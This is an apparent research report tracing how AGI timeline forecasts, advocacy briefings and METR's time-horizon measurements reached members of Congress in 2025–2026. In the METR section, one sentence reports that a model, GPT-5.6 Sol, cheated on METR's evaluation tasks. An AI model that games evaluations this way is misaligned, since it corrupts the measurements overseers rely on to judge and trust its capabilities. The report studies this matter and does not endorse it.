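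The history is also evidence about whether former insiders simply picked up short timelines at work. In November 2020, well before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo already saw about a 50 percent chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. His median for AGI did fall from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined, however. Lifland, who never worked at OpenAI, wrote that his median moved in 2024 from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines.

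In 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They now track a milestone they call an automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The authors also conceded some misses. For example, the scenario has China's government starting to merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

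That update also made the forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. If Congress passed a law that delayed AGI by five years, the forecasts would not be wrong as a result.

### Its trace in Congress

The best evidence that the scenario reached Congress is that the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists "congressional staffers" among the past participants in its tabletop exercise, which the group had run more than 30 times. The page gives no names, employers or dates for them. Each session takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 in the scenario's timeline, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen the company's AI.

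Playing the exercise counts as exposure to the scenario, but players accept its date as a premise and don't have to be persuaded of it. An aide could have spent an afternoon arguing about what the president should do next without asking whether any of it could happen by 2027. Most sessions end with someone building superintelligence, which may be what an aide would remember to tell the member.

AI 2027 thanks Helen Toner and Samuel Hammond, who both testified to Congress in 2025, for reviewing a draft. It also thanks Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, so reviewing the text didn't mean agreeing with it. In their testimony, Toner quoted chief executives' dates and Hammond cited Clark's. Hammond took his own date, 2029, from a 1999 book by Ray Kurzweil that he had read as a kid, which predicted human-level AI by that year. It was the only book anyone at Hammond's hearing credited with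 a date. "Current trend lines suggest he was dead on," Hammond said of Kurzweil, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript.

Nobody mentioned *AI 2027* on September 17 or in the June 25 exchanges about AGI. Nathaniel Moran's remark in June that AI would "soon" do its own research matches the scenario's central idea, published 12 weeks earlier, but similar wording doesn't show that he got the idea there. *AI 2027* notes that safety researchers had been discussing automated AI research for years, and Moran could have heard about it from any of them.

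Published forecasts may also have reached members through the Center for AI Policy, Larsen's old organization. Its article *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* focused on the same year as *AI 2027*, and the group wanted national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. But nothing connects the article to a particular member's statement.

The best-known politician to have read AI 2027, JD Vance, had left the Senate in January 2025 to become vice president. That May he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," meaning Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. We don't count this as a named source because Vance was no longer a senator and didn't say the paper had shaped his expectations. His reading it may have made the scenario more respectable among Republicans in Congress, though we found none who said so.

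Kokotajlo eventually testified on September 30, 2026, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He never mentioned AI 2027 by name in his five-minute opening talk, which is reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He told senators that companies could automate the whole AI research process "any year now" and guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of this by the end of 2028. He wanted the companies to disclose more and to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to perhaps 10 percent.

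Kokotajlo's date is already hard to establish from secondhand accounts. Two months after his testimony, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a podcast with Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil. Patel wrote that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, which roughly fits the testimony, but also that he "expects superintelligence next year," which would be 2027. A senator whose staff read only the second statement would get a date at least a year earlier than the one Kokotajlo gave the subcommittee.

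None of this can explain what members expected in 2025, but it does show that a committee will invite a forecaster, since Hawley's did. In July 2026 the authors published a follow-up calling for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they knew they faced "a gridlocked Congress," so they seem to have had modest hopes of Congress by then.

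### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar forecast, the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also predicted that the US government would take charge of building it, in a project starting by about 2027 or 2028.

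The essay therefore gave an early date, but we haven't established whether any member cited the essay. Nobody named it at the September 17 hearing. It clearly reached Kokotajlo and colleagues, because AI 2027 links to its chapter on security. AI 2027 also calls superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible," which echoes the essay's wording, perhaps unintentionally.

One of Aschenbrenner's phrases may have reached Congress through Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2030 we would have superintelligence "in the true sense of the word." Seven months later, Altman used the same phrase to describe OpenAI's new goal, and Toner quoted Altman's sentence to a House subcommittee in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. Altman could have taken the phrase from Aschenbrenner, his former employee, or used it because it is a common expression. A member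 who repeated it would probably have credited Altman.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by congressional leaders, had an easier route to Congress because its job is to advise Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. The recommendation went to Congress as a whole, so every member's office was at least exposed to it. As reported, the proposal called for a race to AGI but gave no date for reaching it.

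It is also hard to say who in Congress took up the commission's proposal. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported in March that "congressional policymakers" were considering such a push, but it named none of them. Its evidence was the commission's own proposal, which doesn't show that anyone in Congress was considering it. The Manhattan Project comparison had reached at least one member by June, when Ritchie Torres asked Clark about it. He may not have gotten it from the commission, since Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March.

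Schmidt opposed the idea that same month in a paper written with Alexandr Wang and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They argued that if one country raced for superintelligence, its rivals would try to sabotage the project or even strike first. Experts at RAND doubted that sabotage would be so easy, because cloud computing leaves no single site to attack and a rival's progress on software is hard to see. The dispute was about what China would do, and it would be much the same whether AGI was three years away or fifteen. A month later, Schmidt and Wang testified to the committee whose chairman had been impressed by Schmidt's book.

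### Burlison and the "ultraintelligent machine"

On September 17, 2025, Eric Burlison called AI "one of my favorite topics" and then read out a sixty-year-old passage by I. J. Good. This was the clearest case that year of a member putting a text about superintelligence on the record. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he expected it to cause an "intelligence explosion." AI 2027 describes the same feedback loop, but sets it in 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain.

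Burlison named Good, which gives a source for the idea but not for any date. His version ended with the claim that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make. In Good's 1965 paper, the same sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often quote the passage without that condition, so Burlison may never have seen it.

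When Burlison then asked about AI self-improvement, Hammond said engineers at AI companies joked that they no longer coded and just kicked the AI to fix the bugs. He also described AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes its own algorithms and had beaten a 47-year-old mathematical record. Burlison had brought an article about AlphaEvolve and submitted it for the record. He evidently wanted to connect Good's theory to an existing system, and a Google product announcement served that purpose better than a forecast would have.

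But Burlison doesn't seem to have expected the intelligence explosion to leave people with nothing to do. Minutes after reading that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind," he compared AI to the tractor and said it would magnify what each worker could produce, "and, thus, you need the individual." He also agreed with Nicol Turner Lee when she said she didn't think robots would be bossing people around yet.

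Good wrote in his paper that it was more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but this prediction is not in the passage Burlison read.

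## What did advocacy groups, think tanks and staff supply?

Advocacy groups mostly told Congress why superintelligence would be dangerous, and they rarely mention when it might arrive in their own accounts of their briefings. The best-documented case is Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. He testified on June 25 that nobody knew when AGI might come, and two members then cited him on the dangers. The larger briefing campaigns are documented mainly by the groups' own counts of their meetings.

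### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two AI races with China, one for commercial, military and political advantage and another toward superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligent system no matter which country built it.

The U.S. House of Representatives posted a written version of Beall's statement that is blunter than what he said at the hearing. It includes a pronunciation guide for Raja Krishnamoorthi's surname, so it was probably the script Beall planned to read. The script uses "existential" three times, but Beall never said the word at the hearing, where he changed "existential challenge" to "strategic challenge." He also left out the claim that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and a suggestion that the United States might need a treaty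 with China, but kept the milder idea of a narrow dialogue.

Beall's prepared statement never mentions AGI or suggests when superintelligence might arrive, so an aide who read it to prepare for the hearing would have found no timeline to pass on. Beall added the remark about unknown timelines and the "San Francisco consensus" when he spoke. He gave his estimate that superintelligence could come "in the next several years" in an answer to Seth Moulton about international norms.

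Beall may have softened his language for a committee that mainly wanted to beat China. He was more direct in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers, where he said many people in Washington were unaware of the possibility that AGI "could be here soon," or discounted it. He partly blamed researchers who had thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with the government. So he evidently thought Washington needed to hear about short timelines, but he spent only a sentence or two on them when he addressed the committee.

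### What members took from him

Jill Tokuda and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, attributed warnings to Beall by name. The transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lets us compare their versions with his.

| What Beall said or wrote | What the member credited to him |
|---|---|
| Wrote of "existential risk" from superintelligence | Tokuda: superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face" |
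| People may be getting numb to headlines about the AI race with China | Johnson: people may be numb to headlines about "all of the dangers of AI" |
| Keeping advanced chips from China is "one of the most critical national security issues" of the time | Johnson: "this is the most important national security challenge of our time" |
| If any nation develops superintelligence, "we could be facing a crisis" | Johnson: "if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis" |

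Tokuda used the word "existential", which is in Beall's written statement but not in what he said aloud, so she or her staff had probably read the statement. The word is common in discussions of AI risk, though, so she might have used it anyway. She told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" how serious the threat was, so he is a named source for her description of the danger, but she didn't attribute a date to him. She also said many experts saw AGI as a precursor to superintelligence, which isn't in his statement, so he wasn't her only source.

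Beall had warned that everyone could be in trouble if anyone built superintelligence. In his last and most important change, Johnson turned this into a warning about coming second. "Okay. I get it. We have got to win," he said, and asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad. Beall had cut the line that would have contradicted him most directly. Ritchie Torres, who spoke next, also treated superintelligence as a race that one country could win.

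Johnson said the hearing had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." He didn't say what had scared them or when he expected the crisis.

Members repeated Beall's practical advice more accurately. He had recommended two urgent steps to Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican. One was to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services. The other was to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to publish for anyone to download. Nathaniel Moran repeated both a few minutes later and credited Beall. Both steps would make sense even if AGI were twenty years away.

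### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied for mandatory safety rules. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an unusually detailed account of its private meetings as part of an appeal for donations. He counted 406 congressional meetings and 20 events in a little under two years. The group never had more than ten full-time employees.

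Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover only about 60 people, so he presumably meant aides in a few key offices and committees. CAIP used the half-hour meetings to explain the catastrophic risks of AI and to introduce aides to experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents. He doesn't mention a date for AGI in his description of the meetings, though one could easily have come up.

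He said he was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. These staffers are unlikely to have had a firm view on whether AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2040. When CAIP brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting," so it asked for mandatory safety audits instead. These details are more believable because he was raising funds and had reason to exaggerate his group's influence, yet they show how little many offices knew after two years of such meetings.

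In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also brought demonstrations to a House office building. Teams from 14 universities showed AI tools that designed new viruses, produced fake audio and misrepresented where drones were deployed, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, joined the staffers there and toured the exhibits for half an hour. The demonstrations showed what AI could already do, so visitors could be alarmed by them without believing any forecast.

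Green-Lowe claimed some effect on members. He said three offices, which he didn't name, had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He also said that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, wrote a letter to AI chief executives that echoed language from CAIP's survey of candidates. This is better evidence of influence than similar wording alone, because CAIP had dealt with Kean before he wrote the letter. But the letter was about the companies' voluntary security commitments, so it doesn't show when Kean expected AGI.

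CAIP shut down later in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. A former employee's account, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, says CAIP's eight congressional briefings reached more than 150 staffers, but admits "we don't really know" whether the work made a difference. For comparison, *Making the Case to Congress*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, says the think tank reached between 250 and 300 congressional staff in one week in June 2025. That figure covers all of Cato's subjects, but it suggests that an aide could easily have missed a group of CAIP's size.

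### ControlAI's late start

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Its US campaign reached many offices, but mostly too late to explain what members said at the June and September hearings. ControlAI says on its website that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 ControlAI post by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says that about one staff member had personally briefed 18 members and over 90 congressional offices in the previous five months, which began around November 2025.

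Miotti and colleagues want officials to understand superintelligence, AI that improves itself, computing power, the risk of human extinction and how an international ban could work. Their list includes no arrival date, and the ban they propose doesn't depend on one. They report that most of the lawmakers they met, in all countries, had never had anyone explain the extinction risk to them.

ControlAI's totals are easy to misread because it works in several countries. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, most of them outside the United States. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described briefings for British parliamentarians and their teams. A volunteer, Alon Torres (2026), then promised tips from "140+ congressional briefings" in a set of handouts for meetings with congressional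 offices. The handouts credit ControlAI as a source, so these were almost certainly the British briefings, mislabeled as congressional.

The figures also come from the group itself, in posts where it asks for support. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), covered only the group's work in Britain.

Some advocates passed on what AI executives said. In the handout *AI Safety Briefing*, Torres tells congressional offices that Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. ControlAI's website also cites warnings from the heads of AI companies. Helen Toner relayed the chief executives' forecast dates to a House subcommittee. An office that heard from both a company and its critics might think it had two sources when the critics were quoting the company.

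### Other groups

Few congressional offices say publicly which advocates helped them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has the clearest documented role in a member's bill. Rep. Brad Sherman's office says it consulted MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act. Soares can't have been the original source of Sherman's concern, though, because Sherman gave a speech about the dangers of superintelligence as early as 2007.

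MIRI doesn't appear to have supplied the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938. It published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) more than a month after the senators introduced the bill, and the article didn't say MIRI had helped write it. In the article, MIRI praised the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and proposed adding plans for international agreements and requiring companies to disclose information before training a system or using it internally. The article gave no date for superintelligence.

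Green-Lowe wrote that Americans for Responsible Innovation focused on more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary safety standards. He expected Encode Justice, a youth-led group, to help build public support. Neither the Future of Life Institute's January guide nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's offer of technical help included a date for AGI, though an aide could have asked the fund for one.

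The AI Policy Institute, which does polling and education on preparing for AGI, was well placed to supply timelines. According to its funding pitch, Daniel Eth, who oversees its educational materials, studies whether automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and a colleague is among the top 1 percent of competitive forecasters. An office interested in automated AI research might consult a group like this. Moran talked about the subject at the June hearing, but nothing beyond that shared interest connects Moran to the institute.

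### Inside the offices

Staff decide which of these groups to listen to. According to the former CAIP employee, Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, one half-hour meeting could use up the whole year's time. Aides who specialized in AI had far more time, since CAIP alone met some of them every quarter. So a few specialists could have known a great deal about timelines while most of their colleagues knew nothing.

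García Martínez quotes another advocate's examples of how basic the questions could be. In February 2025, the advocate met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data center was. Both anecdotes come from one advocate, and advocates tend to remember the worst cases.

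AI companies also talk directly to staff. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House committee aides about their latest models and the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. If it was already doing so in 2025, aides could have heard its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 before Jack Clark testified. Outsiders can't check this, because briefings leave little public record, especially when they are classified.

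Fellows placed through programs such as TechCongress and Horizon spend more time in a congressional office than any visitor. They can explain a new forecast on the day it comes out and help decide which witnesses and advocates the office hears from next. But a fellow who knows about short AGI timelines may not believe them, and the member may never ask the fellow about them.

Advocacy groups also hire people who have worked in Congress. CAIP hired three lobbyists who each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. One of them, Kate Forscey, had advised Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, on technology. The AI Policy Institute's communications director had spent five years working in Congress. These hires know which aides to call, and an aide might trust a forecast from a former colleague more than the same one from a stranger.

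The Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that hosts policy discussions, scheduled a trip for members called "AI and America's Place in the World" for May 26–31, 2025, according to a House Committee on Ethics filing. The trip ended less than four weeks before the June 25 hearing. The filing is evidence that members spent several days on AI, but the trip's title doesn't show whether any speaker discussed when AGI would arrive.

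### Hinson's question

On June 25, Hinson raised the suspicion that a small network was shaping what Washington heard about AI. She told Clark that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given heavily to AI safety work. She asked how the company managed "potential areas of conflict of interest" while helping shape national AI policy.

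Clark replied that Anthropic had "a simple goal" of winning the race and making reliable technology. He said the company worked with people from many backgrounds and wanted to bring good answers to hearings. He didn't mention Open Philanthropy or say how Anthropic handled conflicts. Hinson didn't press him and asked Beall about Chinese espionage.

The blogger thezvi objected that the question treated trying to prevent human extinction as a conflict of interest while ignoring lobbying by the big technology companies. He was also disappointed that Clark didn't openly defend concern about extinction, though he understood why Clark was cautious.

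Hinson's question was still fair. If one foundation pays for a research group, an advocacy group and a fellowship, a member could hear the same view from all three and mistake it for independent agreement. The view could still be right, but the agreement would be weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Hinson didn't claim this had happened, and she didn't mention AGI timelines.

CAIP lobbied for strong AI safety laws more openly than almost any other group, and donors let it close. The former employee estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and complained that funders preferred research. Others familiar with the decision blamed CAIP's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly. The closure suggests that donors weren't putting much money into lobbying, which weakens the theory that they were paying to create panic in Congress. They could still have influenced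 Congress through research and fellowships.

By 2026, both sides of the argument were accusing each other of being paid. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the origins of Humans First, a campaign that promotes AI regulation to Trump supporters, to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. A woman defending the campaign replied that its critics were the real "grifters" and that many people had stayed silent because they had taken money from "big AI."

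The industry had far more people and money. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists that year at four companies: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Both figures come from people arguing for more safety advocacy, and the lobbyists also worked on taxes, antitrust and much else. If one in ten of them worked on AI, they would still have outnumbered CAIP's staff by about three to one.

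Much of that lobbying tried to make members less worried about advanced AI. In 2024, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. A year earlier, his co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said he was "freaked out" by such models, but he now said he would "need to know what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. Lieu was asking about harm, so he could have said this even if he expected AGI within three years.

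## How did measurements of AI progress enter the debate?

In the clearest case from 2025, a witness brought the measurements to Congress, but the members present didn't take them up. On September 17, Samuel Hammond told a House Oversight subcommittee that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, he said, in 8 to 14 months AI agents would be able to do a task that takes a person a full workday. He took his figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's later measurements showed AI passing that mark in about six months. In his spoken testimony, Hammond didn't mention that METR's headline figure is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

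### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.) introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by the time humans need to do the same tasks.

METR starts by paying people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a result that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it records two hours.

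Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. AI agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the AI's chance of completing a task that takes people a time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

METR picks the values of *h* and *b* that best match the AI's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the AI's 50 percent time horizon. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes task difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

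Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that steady doubling fit the data much better than a straight line.

### Hammond's two doublings

Hammond told the subcommittee that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, could "coherently execute" tasks that take human engineers 2 hours 17 minutes on average. He said tasks that take a full workday were "only two doublings away." The count in the table starts in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

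| Doublings | Time horizon | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| 1 | 4 hours 34 minutes | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| 2 | 9 hours 8 minutes | April 2026 | October 2026 |

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the trend will continue at one of those two rates. The rates probably differ because they are measured from different starting years. Using the set of tasks it had used in 2025, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 and 109 days for models since 2024. So anyone using the four-month rate was assuming that a recent speed-up would last.

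Hammond also treated GPT-5's horizon as exact, although METR's confidence interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The horizon would reach eight hours in about 20 months if it started at 68 minutes and doubled every seven months, but in about three months if it started at 281 minutes and doubled every four months.

The doublings may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, while longer ones got steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's original estimates put GPT-4 at under ten minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly an hour in early 2025, so some of the fast growth in between probably came from the easier range below 30 minutes,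 whereas both of Hammond's doublings were above 30 minutes.

METR also had few tasks long enough to test an eight-hour forecast. Its 2025 set included only 14 that took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just six of those and estimated how long the other eight would take.

### Why an eight-hour horizon isn't a day's work

An employer who gave five separate day-long tasks to an AI with an eight-hour horizon should expect it to finish two or three. METR's 80 percent horizon is more useful for someone who needs the work done reliably. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. If a later model had an eight-hour horizon and its success rate fell with task length in the same way, it would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half.

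GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People could draw opposite conclusions from the same model depending on which success rate they used. One reader who replied to tdo took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario's curve appeared to need about four hours at that rate by the end of the year. A month or so later, Hammond used GPT-5's 50 percent figure in a warning that self-improving AI was "coming sooner than many realize." The reader was right that models would fall short of four hours by the end of the year, when the best 80 percent horizon was a little over an hour.

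METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and don't involve dealing with other people. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an experienced employee might do the tasks much faster.

Hammond gave a reason to expect this gap. He said reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, could in principle produce superhuman agents wherever "success can be objectively benchmarked," and called math and software engineering "the low-hanging fruit." METR's measurements mostly covered these fields.

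### What METR measured in 2026

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
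| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon passed eight hours about two months earlier than even Hammond's faster rate implied. The estimate's range starts at 5.3 hours, so the true horizon may have been shorter than an eight-hour workday. Mythos Preview's entire range was above eight hours in April, the month implied by the faster rate.

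So Hammond was, if anything, slightly too cautious about the 50 percent horizon, partly because his starting figure was probably too low. In January 2026 METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon on a larger set of tasks and raised it from 138 minutes to 214, little more than one doubling short of eight hours. However, METR (2026) also reported that fixing a statistical mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

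None of the models in the table came close to eight hours at an 80 percent success rate. A member who had heard "a full 8-hour workday" and pictured a dependable employee would have overestimated all of them.

By then METR was having trouble measuring the best models. It warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That month METR (2026) also failed to find an upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though it judged that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

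In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Hammond's faster rate, extended to December 2026, gives about 36 hours, which is close to a work week, so it has held up well.

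The models did much worse when the work required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

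Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison using OpenAI's data on its own research. He calculated that an extrapolation of METR's results put the best models' 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times what OpenAI's data implied, which would be about 12 minutes. He reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from another index of AI ability, so METR's own measurements may be less far off.

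The estimated rate of progress is more certain than the estimated time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Hammond's claim about the speed of progress therefore rested on better evidence than his claim about what GPT-5 could do.

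### Clark, Kurzweil and the trend

METR's trend doesn't give a date for AGI, so Hammond got his dates elsewhere. He cited Jack Clark's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, but leaned toward 2029, the date in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book.

The three reasons to expect AGI soon overlapped, though a listener could easily have heard METR's data, Clark's forecast and an old prediction coming true as separate evidence. Clark's company, Anthropic, built several of the models on METR's chart, so his forecast and METR's data partly reflected the same progress. Clark may also have known about unreleased models, which would have been separate evidence, but Hammond cited only the date Clark had forecast.

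Kurzweil couldn't have copied either of them, since he made his forecast 26 years earlier. But Hammond trusted the forecast because current trends seemed to bear it out. If METR's trend is the reason to believe the forecast, the forecast can't also be evidence for the trend. Hammond had known the book since childhood, so he may also have had 2029 in mind before he saw METR's data.

It is also hard to derive a 2029 date for human-level AI from METR's trend. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would grow to about ten work weeks by the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or about nine work years if it doubled every four. A forecaster would have to decide which of those counts as human-level AI and assume that progress on software carries over to everything else. Even so, optimists cited METR's chart to claim that AGI was close, and people worried about safety cited it as a sign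 of catastrophe, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

Clark's date for "powerful AI" is at least two years before Kurzweil's for human-level AI, even though powerful AI sounds more capable. Hammond didn't try to reconcile the dates. He expected AI to stay uneven for at least several more years, able to prove new theorems while struggling with things people find trivial, and he thought robots were many years from matching people at every physical task.

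Hammond said that, in his own view, it was "plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025, less than four months away. This was the nearest date he gave, and no member asked him about it.

### What members did with the data

None of the six members at the September hearing mentioned METR or Epoch AI, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, though members may have cited either group elsewhere. Mace told Hammond she was struck by the part of his testimony about computing power and energy. When she turned to the singularity, she started from Elon Musk's date and did not mention the doubling times.

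Hammond had a use for the data beyond predicting dates. His first recommendation was that the government monitor the most advanced AI in real time, and he repeated it when Eli Crane asked about regulation. "We do not want the government to be the last one to know," he said. Crane then asked where the United States gets its computer chips.

Nobody at the hearing challenged METR's figures. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings said she was "far more skeptical of AGI" because people didn't know enough, but she didn't say whether the measurements affected her view.

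Eric Burlison's article about AlphaEvolve was the only document a member submitted during the hearing. He had it before Hammond mentioned the system, so he or his staff had evidently found the example on their own. The article came from Google, which had an interest in making its system look impressive. AlphaEvolve's mathematical record showed that AI could do something people hadn't managed, but a single result can't show how fast AI is improving or when it will match people at other work.

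*What Washington Says About AGI* quotes a statement from Bill Foster of Illinois that he had been "tracking the exponential growth of AI capabilities for decades." Foster is a physicist who first programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, in the 1990s. He named no dataset and gave no date for AGI. Exponential growth doesn't imply a date, because something can double every year and still be a long way from its goal. METR's chart goes back only to 2019, so it can't be where Foster first got the idea that AI capabilities were growing exponentially.

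## Was it the forecasts that alarmed members, or something else?

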